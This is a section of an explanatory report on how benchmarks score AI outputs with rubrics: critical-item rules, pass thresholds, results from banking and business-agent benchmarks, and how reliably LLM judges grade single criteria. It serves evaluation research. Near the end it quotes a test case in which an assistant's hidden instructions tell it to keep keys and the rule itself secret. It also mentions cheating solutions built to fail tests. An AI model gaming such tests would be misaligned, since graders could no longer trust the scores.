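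Any rule with such sharp effects needs testing on known cases. Vrdoljak and colleagues accept a task only if the author's solution scores 1 and the unchanged code scores 0. For 35 tasks they also wrote alternative valid solutions that must pass, and for 30 they wrote cheating solutions that must fail. A medical rubric could be tested the same way, with a few acceptable answers that phrase the emergency advice differently and a few fluent ones that omit it.

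### Groups of items that count only if all hold

Some items are critical only to one part of an answer. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web, handles this by arranging criteria in a tree. In a furniture-shopping task, the budget is a critical item, while each of five requested pieces earns partial credit. The rule is called "gate-then-average", and *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, writes it out for each group:

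$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical member scores below 1}\\ \text{average of the non-critical members} & \text{if every critical member scores 1}\\ 1 & \text{if every critical member scores 1 and there are no others}\end{cases}$$

The group's result then becomes one member's score in the group above it.

With the chest-pain items in a single group, A scores 0. B scores 33% because it meets three of the nine ordinary items and gets no credit for the emergency advice, which serves only as a gate. C also scores 0, tying with A, even though it contains the one thing the user needed.

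How the tree groups items also changes the grade, because the grouping implicitly weights them. If the four main items form one group and the five minor ones another, B's average becomes (75% + 0%)/2, or 37.5%.

The effect of a critical item depends on where the author places it. Suppose the author keeps the original weights and groups the emergency advice with noting when the pain began and offering to answer questions. If failing the advice cancels only that group, A loses four more points and still passes with 65%. Failing the advice determines the whole grade only if the group is also critical at the next level up. But a critical group must score a full 1, so if the four main items formed a critical group, B would score 0 for not asking about medical history.

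*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint slides, rejects gate-then-average because it can give 0 to an agent that made real progress. In its example, an agent adds a required circle to a diagram but puts it in the wrong place and leaves a related chart unchanged. The benchmark's formula gives proportional credit for critical steps, and errors on the other steps lower the score without reducing it to 0. This choice is compatible with Maloo's argument because KWBench tests whether someone could safely rely on the finished work, while PPT-Eval measures how far an agent got.

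### Two thresholds

A grader who needs only a pass or a fail can set separate standards for the two kinds of item:

$$\text{pass if every critical item is met and } \frac{x}{S} \ge t_2$$

Here *x* is the number of points earned on the ordinary items and *t*₂ is their own pass mark.

*Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (Nwokoma, Anyasi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 training programme in Nigeria that set a higher pass mark for critical steps than for others. Sixty-two health workers learned to provide a hormonal intrauterine device, then demonstrated counselling, insertion and removal in a simulated setting. Assessors used a 62-step checklist. To pass, a trainee had to perform all of the critical steps and at least 80% of the others correctly.

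The average score was 94%. Two trainees failed the insertion station for missing critical steps, not for low totals. One did not cut the device's strings as the checklist required. Both repeated the station and passed. They learned from the rule what to correct, which they could not have learned from a total of 94%. All the trainees already had experience with a similar device, so the results are weak evidence on whether 80% is the right standard for the other steps.

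The number of failures also depended heavily on which items were marked essential. The checklist marked having equipment ready as essential at the counselling station but not at the insertion station, where 13 of the 62 trainees missed it. If it had been essential there too, at least 13 trainees, rather than two, would have failed that station at the first attempt.

Chest-pain responses A and B both fail under the Nigerian thresholds. A lacks the advice, and B has only 50% of the ordinary points. B passed the earlier version, which set the second threshold at 60% of the total, only because the 10 points for the advice counted towards it. Authors should therefore state whether the second threshold includes the critical items, because if it does, points for those items can make up for weakness elsewhere.

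### Critical items first, then the total

A grader can rank responses by the number of critical items each one meets and use the total only to break ties. B comes first, then C, A and D. Any weight above *S* gives the same order, but with this method the author does not have to find that weight or distort the percentages.

If responses are ranked first by how many critical items they miss, the total score matters only when they tie. Ties become rare as the number of critical items grows, so the total hardly ever affects the ranking. Counting also treats every critical item as equally serious, so a response that misses a warning about a lethal dose can tie with one that misses a lesser item. Checklist authors can compare the most serious items first, but they then have to agree on how to rank the items by seriousness.

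The strict rule can also cause problems when it is used to rank models rather than single responses. Suppose one model meets all critical items on 97.1% of prompts and another on 97.0%, but the second has a much higher average total. The strict rule ranks the first model higher because of a difference that could easily be chance. Evaluators should treat such small differences as ties and rank the models by average total instead.

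### How the rules compare

The table shows the four responses under each rule, rounded where necessary.

| Rule | A: thorough, no advice | B: advice, half the rest | C: advice only | D: causes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 75% | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Weight raised to 21 | 59% | 71% | 41% | 10% |
| Weight raised to 31 | 49% | 75% | 51% | 8% |
| Penalty of 10 for omission, clipped at zero | 50% | 62.5% | 25% | 0% |
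| Gate to zero | 0% | 62.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Cap at 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| One group, gate-then-average | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Advice and 60% of the total | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Advice and 80% of the other points | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Critical items first, then total | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 4th |

A larger weight and the critical-first ranking both preserve the order among failing responses, so A and D remain distinct. A penalty also preserves this order until scores reach the floor. A cap still gives A and D different scores, but it gives the same score to all failing responses that would otherwise score above it. A gate gives every failing response the same score, and a pass/fail grade also removes the differences among passing responses.

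The rules that lose the most information are the easiest to explain. Anyone can understand that an answer fails if it doesn't tell a person with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. It is harder to explain why a weight should be 21, or why a cap should be 50% rather than 40%. Trees are even harder to explain, because a reader has to trace each failure upwards to see what it cancelled.

The first column also shows how much one wrong verdict can change a score. Suppose a response meets all ten criteria, but the judge wrongly fails it on the emergency advice. It then receives A's score, losing 25 points under the plain sum, 50 under the 50% cap, and all 100 under the gate. If the judge instead wrongly credits A with the advice, A scores 100% or passes under every rule, including the gate, because no formula can correct a missed failure.

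### Which rule suits which use

Two thresholds are the best choice for a release decision. The developer needs a yes or no, can explain it in one sentence, and has little need to rank unacceptable responses precisely. A person or a second judge should check the critical verdicts, since one false fail can reverse the result. The developer also needs a limit on the number of critical failures across the whole test set, because the average will hide rare ones.

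Comparing critical items first works better for ranking responses. Courtesies can never outweigh the emergency advice, but the method can still rank two unsafe responses, or two safe ones, against each other. A leaderboard can use this method by publishing the share of prompts without a critical failure next to the average total.

Training needs a graded score, because a model learns from differences between responses to the same prompt. If all sixteen responses in a batch omit the advice, a gate scores each one 0, which leaves the model no differences to learn from. A weight above *S*, or an equivalent penalty without clipping, preserves the differences and puts the first response that includes the advice ahead of all the others.

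When every response in a batch omits the required advice, a graded score still favours the most thorough of the unsafe answers. A gate avoids this problem, and it becomes more attractive once most batches contain at least one response that passes, because the model then has a safe answer to learn from.

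## How benchmark results change when critical items decide

A model's average score can be very different from its strict pass rate on the same work. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the work of junior investment bankers. GPT-5.4, the best of them, earned 58% of the points on average but met every critical criterion on only 2% of the tasks.

### Several pass rates for one model

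The team, from the AI data company Handshake AI and McGill University, built 100 tasks with current and former bankers. In a typical task, an AI agent has to make a spreadsheet model of a merger or a slide deck for a client, which takes a banker five hours on average. The agent receives the request, some files, and access to market data and company filings. A second agent then checks the finished files against a rubric of about 150 yes/no criteria. A criterion is worth 1 point if nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical. The score for a task is the weighted sum as a percentage.

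Bankers reviewed every critical criterion to confirm that failing it would make a deliverable unfit to share with a client. The scoring formula doesn't enforce this standard. In a rubric with 150 criteria, one critical item carries at most 6.3% of the points, when all the others are worth 1 point each. If all 150 were critical, it would carry less than 1%. Lau and colleagues warn that a deliverable with a score above 95 can still be unfit for a client.

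They therefore report several other measures besides the average. For GPT-5.4 the results are as follows.

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Average weighted score | 58% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 80% | 16% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 80% in all three runs | 13% |
| Tasks with no failed critical criterion | 2% |
| Outputs that bankers rated sendable as they were | 0% |

The 16% is the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4's automatic score reached 80%, not the bankers' verdict on each task. Twenty-one bankers gave 172 ratings to outputs from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a five-point scale from unusable to sendable as is. The team counted the top two levels as acceptable, but no output reached the highest, so in practice "acceptable" meant that the work needed light edits. The team then chose 80% as the cutoff because it best separated acceptable outputs from the rest.

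A high average score can hide a critical failure. If 16% of outputs score at least 80% and only 2% have no critical failure, then at least seven in eight of the high-scoring outputs fail a critical item.

Two published examples show what such failures look like. In the first, GPT-5.4 had to model Raytheon buying General Dynamics. It calculated that the deal would raise Raytheon's earnings per share by 15.2%, close to the 14.5% in the banker's version. But Raytheon's balance sheet did not balance, because the agent had left out $1,802 million of minority interest, the part of its subsidiaries that outside shareholders own. The agent failed one critical item for this error and another for typing in a net income figure where the rubric required a formula. The output scored 54.

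In the second example, Claude Opus 4.6's output scored 44. It valued Uber's business at $174.7 billion, while a critical item required $84.5 billion, give or take 5%. The forecasts account for much of the gap. The agent forecast earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation of $20.0 billion in 2031, about twice the banker's $9.8 billion, and the valuation multiplies that figure by 15. The prompt set the multiple and the discount rate but no growth rates. Unless the accompanying files supplied them, a competent analyst with a different forecast would fail this item too, so it may not be a requirement that every acceptable answer would meet. The lack of formulas in the spreadsheet is harder to excuse, because a banker who changed an assumption would see nothing update.

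The 2% therefore probably includes both serious faults and faults that depend on how the rubric's author worded an item. It may also include mistakes by the judge, which agreed with the bankers' consensus on 88% of individual verdicts.

These figures describe models from spring 2026 and earlier. The *BankerToolBench* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a later score of 76.1% for MiniMax M3. This is well above GPT-5.4's average, though the two results may come from different set-ups. The MiniMax M3 score is also an average, so it doesn't show how often the model met every critical item.

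### Every criterion or every critical criterion

A rule that requires a response to meet every criterion is much harsher than one that requires only the critical ones. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports results under the harsher rule. The benchmark has 91 tasks set within four simulated business projects. For each task, an agent has to search hundreds of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files and produce something like a financial model or a board presentation. A judge marks each item on a list of checks as passed or failed. The launch article describes no critical items.

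Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall pass rate on these checks, but it passed all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks. Artificial Analysis also charts the share of tasks on which each model passes at least 80% of the checks, which helps readers tell a model that usually comes close to passing them all from one that is far off.

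The 3% on AA-Briefcase and the 2% on BankerToolBench look alike, but they measure different things. The first counts flawless tasks, and the second allows any number of lesser faults. How demanding either rule is depends on the number of items it covers. If a model meets each item with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *n* of them with probability

$$p^n$$

The table shows the share of tasks on which such a model would meet every item.

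| Number of items | Meets each 90% of the time | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 55% | 74% |
| 150 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% | 22% |

A model that meets each item 98% of the time passes 82% of tasks with 10 required items and 5% of tasks with 150. To pass half of the tasks with 150 items, it would have to meet each one 99.5% of the time. With so many items, requiring the model to meet every one is a poor test of whether the work is usable.

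The same arithmetic makes the 2% pass rate on BankerToolBench hard to interpret, because Lau and colleagues do not state how many critical items a typical task has. With seven independent critical items, a model that met each one 58% of the time would pass about 2% of tasks. With 30, the same pass rate would mean the model met each one 88% of the time. A developer would draw different conclusions from these two cases, so benchmarks that publish a strict pass rate should also publish the number of required items.

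A strict pass rate can't be worked out from an average score alone, because real failures cluster within tasks. An agent that misreads the main source file, for example, will fail many items on the same task. Suppose a model meets all 150 items on 90% of tasks and 80% of the items on the rest. Its average is 98%, and it passes 90% of tasks under the strict rule. If failures were independent, the same average would give a pass rate of 5%.

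The mean score and the completion rate stay close together when tasks have very few criteria. Mercor's benchmark APEX-Agents includes investment-banking tasks, which Lau and colleagues say are typically graded on fewer than three criteria. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* reports that an agent running Gemini 3.7 Flash has a mean score of 77.1% and completes 71.3% of the tasks. If completing a task means meeting all its criteria, the gap is only 5.8 percentage points. With two independent criteria per task, the completion rate would be about 59%, so either many tasks have a single criterion or the failures cluster on the same tasks. A small gap may also mean that the rubrics cover very little. The bankers who worked with Lau and colleagues complained that incomplete rubrics on earlier benchmarks could reward unusable work.

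The number of items can also understate how much a rubric demands, since one item may contain several requirements. Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite*, a public sample that doesn't count towards the scores, includes a check on how a report divides a food company's sales between channels. The report passes only if it meets four conditions, which include naming food service and industrial customers separately and giving retail grocery a share within a set range. If a model met each condition 90% of the time, independently, it would pass the check 66% of the time.

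### A weighted share of the harder criteria

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark with Google DeepMind in November. The benchmark's main result is an average. Its 200 tasks involve files such as building plans, engineering drawings and medical scans. In one, the agent has to compare the floor plans, sections and elevations of a building, find doors and windows that don't match, and present the errors with extracts from the drawings.

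*Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku*, an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports scores of 56.6% for Claude Fable 5.2, 54.3% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 53% for Claude Opus 5.5. Each score is the average weighted share of the harder criteria that the model met. Leaving out the easier criteria keeps simple points from inflating the score, which makes it more informative than a plain total in that respect. But the score is still compensatory, so a model can miss the one mismatched door that matters and still score well.

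The 56.6% is a share of criteria, while the 3% from AA-Briefcase is a share of tasks, so the difference between them doesn't show that agents improved nearly twentyfold in five months. A model that met 56.6% of the criteria on every task would complete none of the tasks.

An average has an advantage when researchers want to measure a change. When the benchmark's developers removed Gemini 4 Carbon's image-viewing tool, its score fell by 5.94 percentage points, according to Spider's Web. A strict pass rate that started at 2% or 3% could not have fallen that far.

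In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' updated benchmark, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1,811 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,781. These are Elo ratings, which score competitors relative to one another. They combine the pass rate on the checks with head-to-head comparisons of the analysis and presentation. They show which model is ahead, but not whether it now completes 3% or 30% of the tasks.

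### Whether the ranking changes

A rule that fails any response missing a critical item can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model meets nine of ten critical items on every task and always misses the tenth. It averages 90% but passes no tasks. Another model meets all ten items on 80% of tasks and only four on the rest, so it averages 88% but passes 80% of tasks. The first model has one consistent fault, which its developer might fix quickly, while the second does very badly on a fifth of tasks.

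The BankerToolBench results include a fault of the first kind. Lau and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 typed most key figures into their spreadsheets as fixed numbers. Using formulas is a critical item in both examples above, and 86 of the 100 tasks call for a spreadsheet. If most of the rubrics for those tasks include the same item, this habit alone would keep the two models near zero, however well they did everything else.

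Most models tie in the published strict results. GPT-5.4 has the highest average and the highest strict pass rate, 2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest average, 29%, and the lowest strict pass rate, zero. The other seven models all have a strict pass rate of 1%, although their averages range from 31% for Grok 4 to 56% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Grok 4 on 98% of the tasks, but their strict pass rates are the same. GPT-5.4 passed only one more task than the seven tied models, and its two passes in 100 tasks are statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

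Bankers can see differences that the strict rule removes. When they blindly compared outputs from GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 for the same task, their overall preference matched the model with the higher average score 97.8% of the time, excluding ties. Under the strict rule, the two models would tie on at least 97 of the 100 tasks, because between them they pass at most three. Bankers' preferences matched the higher average less often when the models were similar in ability, as in 75.9% of comparisons between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

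When pass rates are well above zero, ranking by pass rate can give a slightly different order from ranking by mean score. *Agents' Last Exam*, whose gates Sun and colleagues describe, reports both. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* lists the top five combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Codex and Ale Claw both use GPT-5.5. Codex leads on pass rate, 24.0% to 23.0%, but Ale Claw leads on mean score, 45.8% to 42.8%. Claude Code and OpenClaw also trade places in the middle of the list. The pass rates differ by about one percentage point, so chance could explain these changes in order. At the hardest level, most combinations have a pass rate of zero, so they tie again.

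A strict rule is therefore a poor way to rank models that nearly always fail it. It becomes more useful as models improve, because it can then separate a reliably acceptable model from one with a similar average score but occasional serious failures.

### Whether a strict pass means that an expert would accept the work

The bankers reviewed the critical items as necessary but not sufficient conditions. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that a deliverable without a critical failure may still not be ready for a client.

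They tested only the average score against experts' ratings. Outputs that scored at least 80% were 3.35 times as likely to be rated acceptable as those that scored lower. One banker's rating predicted another's about equally well, with a ratio of 3.68. But these ratios don't show how likely bankers were to accept an output. If they accepted 10% of the outputs below 80%, for example, they would accept about a third of those at or above it. The team also chose the 80% threshold because it gave the best ratio on these same ratings, so the score may predict ratings less well on new outputs.

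Nobody has published the same comparison for BankerToolBench's critical items, and the existing ratings probably cover too few outputs without a critical failure to make one. The two models that bankers rated had strict pass rates of 2% and 1%, so only two or three of the 172 ratings would be for such outputs. A better test would show bankers outputs with similar average scores, some of which fail exactly one critical item, and ask whether they would send each one, without telling them the verdicts.

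Such a test would need careful raters. After the blind comparisons, the researchers asked bankers about points they might have overlooked, and many admitted that they had missed critical checks, such as whether key values in a spreadsheet came from formulas. Experts who judge quickly may therefore accept work that a rubric rightly fails.

The 2% also can't be compared with a human pass rate, because Lau and colleagues give strict pass rates only for models. Physicians' answers earned little more than a third of the points on HealthBench rubrics in Dhole's test, so bankers might not meet every critical item in a rubric that a colleague wrote. If bankers' deliverables passed only half the time, a model's 2% would still be very low, but 100% would be the wrong target.

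Whether an output is acceptable also depends on how it will be used. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that more than half of the bankers would use the output as a starting point. A number typed into a cell where a formula belongs fails a critical item, but someone who notices it can fix it in a minute. For a draft that an expert will check, the average score and the list of failed items are more useful than the strict verdict. If the agent sends its work straight to a client, the strict verdict is the relevant one because nobody will fix the error first.

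Even a perfect rubric score rules out only the faults that the rubric's author anticipated. For this reason, version 1.1 of Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs on 120 private tasks, adds a separate check. Graders compare each deliverable with the source documents, and a deliverable receives no credit if it contains a material invented claim, even if it meets every criterion.

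## How reliable a judge's verdict on one item is

Under a critical-failure rule, one wrong verdict can decide the grade. Benchmarks often summarize their judge's reliability in a single figure, the share of its verdicts that match those of human experts. A judge can have a high agreement rate and still miss most critical failures.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of verdicts on which two graders match. Some matches happen by chance. Two graders who each mark 90% of items as met at random will match 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

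$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Neither measure distinguishes missed failures from false fails, so graders also need sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures, so a judge with 80% sensitivity misses one failure in five. Specificity is the share of responses meeting the item that the judge marks as meeting it. The rate of false fails is 100% minus the specificity.

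Suppose 50 of 1,000 chest-pain responses omit the emergency advice. The table compares three imaginary judges.

| | Always says "met" | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, out of 50 | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| False fails, out of 950 | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 98.9% | 95.3% |

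All three judges are right about 95% of responses, but the lenient judge lets through 40 of the 50 dangerous ones. The strict judge lets through only five, but half of its 90 fail verdicts are wrong because responses that include the advice are far more common than responses that omit it. A larger share of a judge's fail verdicts are wrong when the failure is rarer.

### How often judges agree with experts

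For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several candidate judges grade responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The chosen judge, o4-mini, agreed with the experts 80.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time, according to Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* page. The page does not define agreement, but the paper's kappas are also close, at 0.60 between the judge and the experts and 0.59 between the two experts.

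A judge that matches experts this well still differs from an expert on about three of the 16 criteria in a typical finance task. Better judges may not help much, since the experts differ from each other just as often. Even when experts accept a criterion as clear and valid, they can disagree about whether a response meets it.

OpenAI compared HealthBench's grader with physicians in a similar way. Akyürek and colleagues use macro F1, which combines missed failures and false fails, weighting "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. They report 0.80 for o4-mini with the experts and 0.81 for the experts with each other, and say that both values are higher than HealthBench's. The difference may come from the medical criteria or from the people who graded them. A weaker judge can't be the only cause, because HealthBench's physicians also agreed with each other less.

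For BankerToolBench, two bankers labelled every criterion independently and a third settled their disagreements. Lau and colleagues report that the judge matched the resulting consensus on 88.2% of verdicts, while the two bankers matched each other on 84.6%. They conclude that the judge is about as reliable as a trained human grader.

That comparison favors the judge, because the bankers' verdicts helped form the consensus. If the third banker only settled disagreements, the consensus matched both of the other bankers on 84.6% of the criteria and one of them on the remaining 15.4%. Those two bankers would then have matched it on 92.3% of the criteria on average, about four points more than the judge.

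The team's later paper, *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), shows the two kinds of error separately. Two bankers graded one AI-produced output for each of 24 of the banking tasks, which had 2,464 criteria in total. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of verdicts, and a senior reviewer set the final labels. The outputs met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion "met" would be right about two thirds of the time.

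The researchers tested several judging programs, including their own, Gandalf. Gandalf runs a language model that can open the spreadsheets and slides, run code and choose what to check. Agent-as-a-Judge, an older program, follows a fixed sequence of steps. The error rates below are calculated from the counts that Dücker and colleagues report. F1 here combines the share of failures that the judge catches with the share of its fail verdicts that are correct.

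| Judging program and model | F1 | Missed failures | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 36% | 10% |
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.86 | 14% | 7% |
| Gandalf, GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 4% | 10% |
| Gandalf, GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.85 | 3% | 16% |

Agent-as-a-Judge was right on 81.5% of verdicts but missed more than a third of the failures. Gandalf's F1 was nearly the same with Gemini 3 Flash as with GPT-6.1-Sol, but Gemini 3 Flash missed about five times as many failures, while GPT-6.1-Sol produced more than twice as many false fails. F1 doesn't show this difference, which matters when choosing a judge for a critical-failure rule.

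Responses in this dataset failed a third of the criteria, and critical failures in a good system should be much rarer. If Gandalf with GPT-5.4 kept the same error rates on the 1,000 chest-pain responses, it would catch about 48 of the 50 dangerous ones and wrongly fail about 90 good ones, so roughly two thirds of its fail verdicts would be wrong. Its actual error rates on such a different task could be higher or lower.

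### Agreement on critical items

None of these agreement figures is for critical items alone. Akyürek and colleagues pooled the grades for all criteria, and Lau and colleagues' 88.2% also covers all items, from nice-to-have to critical. Dücker and colleagues break errors down by kind of check, not by importance. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of items that compare a stated figure with its source, 15.4% of items that trace a value across sheets or files, and 16.1% of items about visual presentation.

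Judges could be more or less accurate on critical items than on the rest. "Tells the user to call emergency services now" is easier to check than "is well organised". But some of the most serious banking faults involve formulas and links between sheets, and every program that Dücker and colleagues tested was wrong on at least 14% of the items about links. An average over all criteria can't show how accurate judges are on the critical ones, particularly when most of the criteria are routine.

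Benchmark developers could measure a judge's reliability on critical items with labels they already have, by reporting sensitivity and specificity for those items alone. However, finding enough failures is difficult. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within ten percentage points, a developer needs around 35 real failures, which means labelling about 700 responses if 5% fail the item. Removing required emergency advice from good responses and measuring how often the judge detects the omission would take less labelling, although deliberate deletions may be easier to detect than natural mistakes.

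### What changes a verdict

Judges tend to be more accurate when they grade one criterion at a time than when they grade a whole checklist at once. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on responses to prompts with several requirements. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% with the whole checklist in one call. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, scored 77.4% and 69.9%. Language models set the reference labels, which matched human labels on only 85% of a sample of 160, but GPT-4.1's 12-point gap is probably too large to be an artefact of labelling errors.

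Grading items in separate calls costs more and does not always help. For Gandalf, Dücker and colleagues found that F1 rose from 0.858 with 64 criteria per session to 0.880 with 16, then fell to 0.870 with 4. Over the same range, the cost of a single grading pass over the dataset rose from $9.87 to $71.85. For a judge that only reads text, a sensible compromise is to grade ordinary items in batches and give each critical item its own call.

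In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that splitting the grading into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler designs. They used five language models and four expert-graded benchmarks to compare a single rubric, a list of items, separate criteria, and two more elaborate prompting methods, metaprompting and automatic prompt optimisation. The single rubric reduced error most consistently, by 9 to 25 percentage points. The list of items sometimes helped small models or tasks with many criteria.

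RAND measured the average distance between the automatic score and the experts' score. A judge can get an overall score nearly right while making mistakes on individual items, because a false fail and a missed failure can cancel out. The results therefore support using one overall rating for the ordinary part of a grade, as did the training experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. They don't show that an overall rating is a good way to detect a missing critical item, where these errors don't cancel out.

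A criterion's wording also affects how reliable the verdict is. In a test of Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three AI research tools against 931 yes/no criteria. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% for criteria about listing things or covering them in depth. A criterion such as "Analyses the risks critically" leaves the judge to decide how much analysis is enough.

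In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on research reports and coding sessions. They first removed about 6% of the criteria they had collected as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to check against. They also excluded criteria that combined several independent conditions. Judges may therefore do worse on a rubric that nobody has screened this way.

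A judge can misgrade even a clear criterion by reacting to the response as a whole. In an example that Peng and colleagues adapted from a real case, a coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses but cites the rule. This violates the criterion that the assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge wrongly marks the criterion as met because the assistant protected the key, which is a different requirement.

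Judges are less accurate on long material. The research reports averaged about 7,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) and the coding sessions about 49,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports and 86.5% on the coding sessions. Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller model, fell from 89.3% to 70.8%. Individual human annotators, measured against the final labels, fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. Length is only part of the explanation, because coding sessions also contain failed attempts and later repairs.

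The judge also needs access to the right evidence. Dücker and colleagues tested this with 396 criteria about personal tasks such as sending messages and booking events. One program, Archipelago, graded from a snapshot of the files converted to text, while Gandalf could query the applications themselves. Archipelago was wrong on 21.8% of verdicts and Gandalf on 5.3%, although their error rates on the banking tasks were close (10.3% and 9.2%). If the critical item is "sent the email to the client", the judge should check the outbox instead of relying on the agent's account.

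The choice of judge model can change scores substantially. Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same set of responses from Qwen2.5-7B. When the models graded the whole checklist in one call without explanations, they marked between 55% (GPT-5.1) and 80% (GPT-4o) of requirements as met. When they graded each criterion separately and explained each verdict, the range narrowed to 62–74%. A developer who changes the judge should retest the critical items before comparing new results with old ones.

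Instructions given with the rubric can also make a judge stricter. When Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf a page of banking conventions and advice on inspecting files, it marked criteria as failed 2.2 percentage points more often. It caught more real failures but also produced more false fails, and its F1 did not measurably change.

The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same response when run again. Repeating the call and taking a majority vote removes some of this variation. If the judge is right on 90% of runs for a given item, a majority of three independent runs is right 97% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a misunderstanding, though. If the judge misunderstands the item and is right on only 40% of runs, the majority is right 35% of the time, even though its verdicts are more consistent. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting improved reliability, but each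 additional vote helped less.

### Using several judges

A panel of different models can correct mistakes that one model makes every time. Autorubric lets the user choose how to combine the votes, and for a critical item this choice determines which error becomes more common. Suppose three judges each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and make mistakes independently.

| The response fails the item if | Sensitivity | Specificity |
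|---|---|---|
| any judge says it fails | 99% | 86% |
| at least two say it fails | 90% | 99% |
| all three say it fails | 51% | almost 100% |

The first rule suits a safety check followed by human review, and the second suits fully automatic grading. Real panels gain less than the table suggests because language models often misjudge the same items.

Tests by Rao and Callison-Burch show that adding judges or repeating runs can bring little gain. They used 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, each graded on one yes/no question about factual accuracy, four rating scales and one question about length. On the 80 conversations reserved for comparing set-ups, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. A panel of all three reached 57.1%, less than Gemini alone. Running the same model three or five times raised Gemini's accuracy by at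 most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. Each set-up was tested only once and most of the items were rating scales, so the results apply only loosely to yes/no criteria. They suggest that adding weak judges to a strong one can make the verdict less accurate.

A panel may be more useful for finding doubtful verdicts than for settling them. Pan and colleagues tested four strong judges on 506 verdicts that humans had also labelled. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, and the best single judge 79.9%. Accuracy on the disputed cases rose to 85.4% when two more models read the judges' explanations and a verdict was accepted only if both agreed. A split vote on a critical item is therefore a good reason to ask a person.

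### Human review

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend human review where judges disagree. Many graders would also want a person to confirm every critical failure. In the example with 1,000 chest-pain responses, a reviewer checking the strict judge's 90 fail verdicts could reverse all 45 false fails. With the lenient judge, the reviewer would see only the 20 responses marked as fails, so the 40 missed failures would still pass.

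Reviewing fail verdicts can't catch failures the judge missed, so it works best when the judge rarely misses any. The grader should also check a random sample of the passes to estimate how many failures the judge misses. Reviewers will also make mistakes, as the 79.6% agreement between PRBench's experts shows, so a second reviewer is worth paying for when a single item decides a release.

A person should review a critical item when a judge answers "cannot assess", even if no judge reports a failure. Autorubric allows that answer, and in most of its tests the program then left the item out of the score. This is harmless for an ordinary item, but if a critical item is left out, a response could pass because the judge couldn't tell whether it was safe.

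### Explanations, quotations and graded examples

In tests by Pan and colleagues, having the judge write an explanation before its verdict raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy on single criteria from 75.5% to 82.2%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 69.0% to 77.4%. The explanation also gives a reviewer something to check. However, Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model may produce a plausible justification after the fact, so the explanation does not prove how the model reached its verdict.

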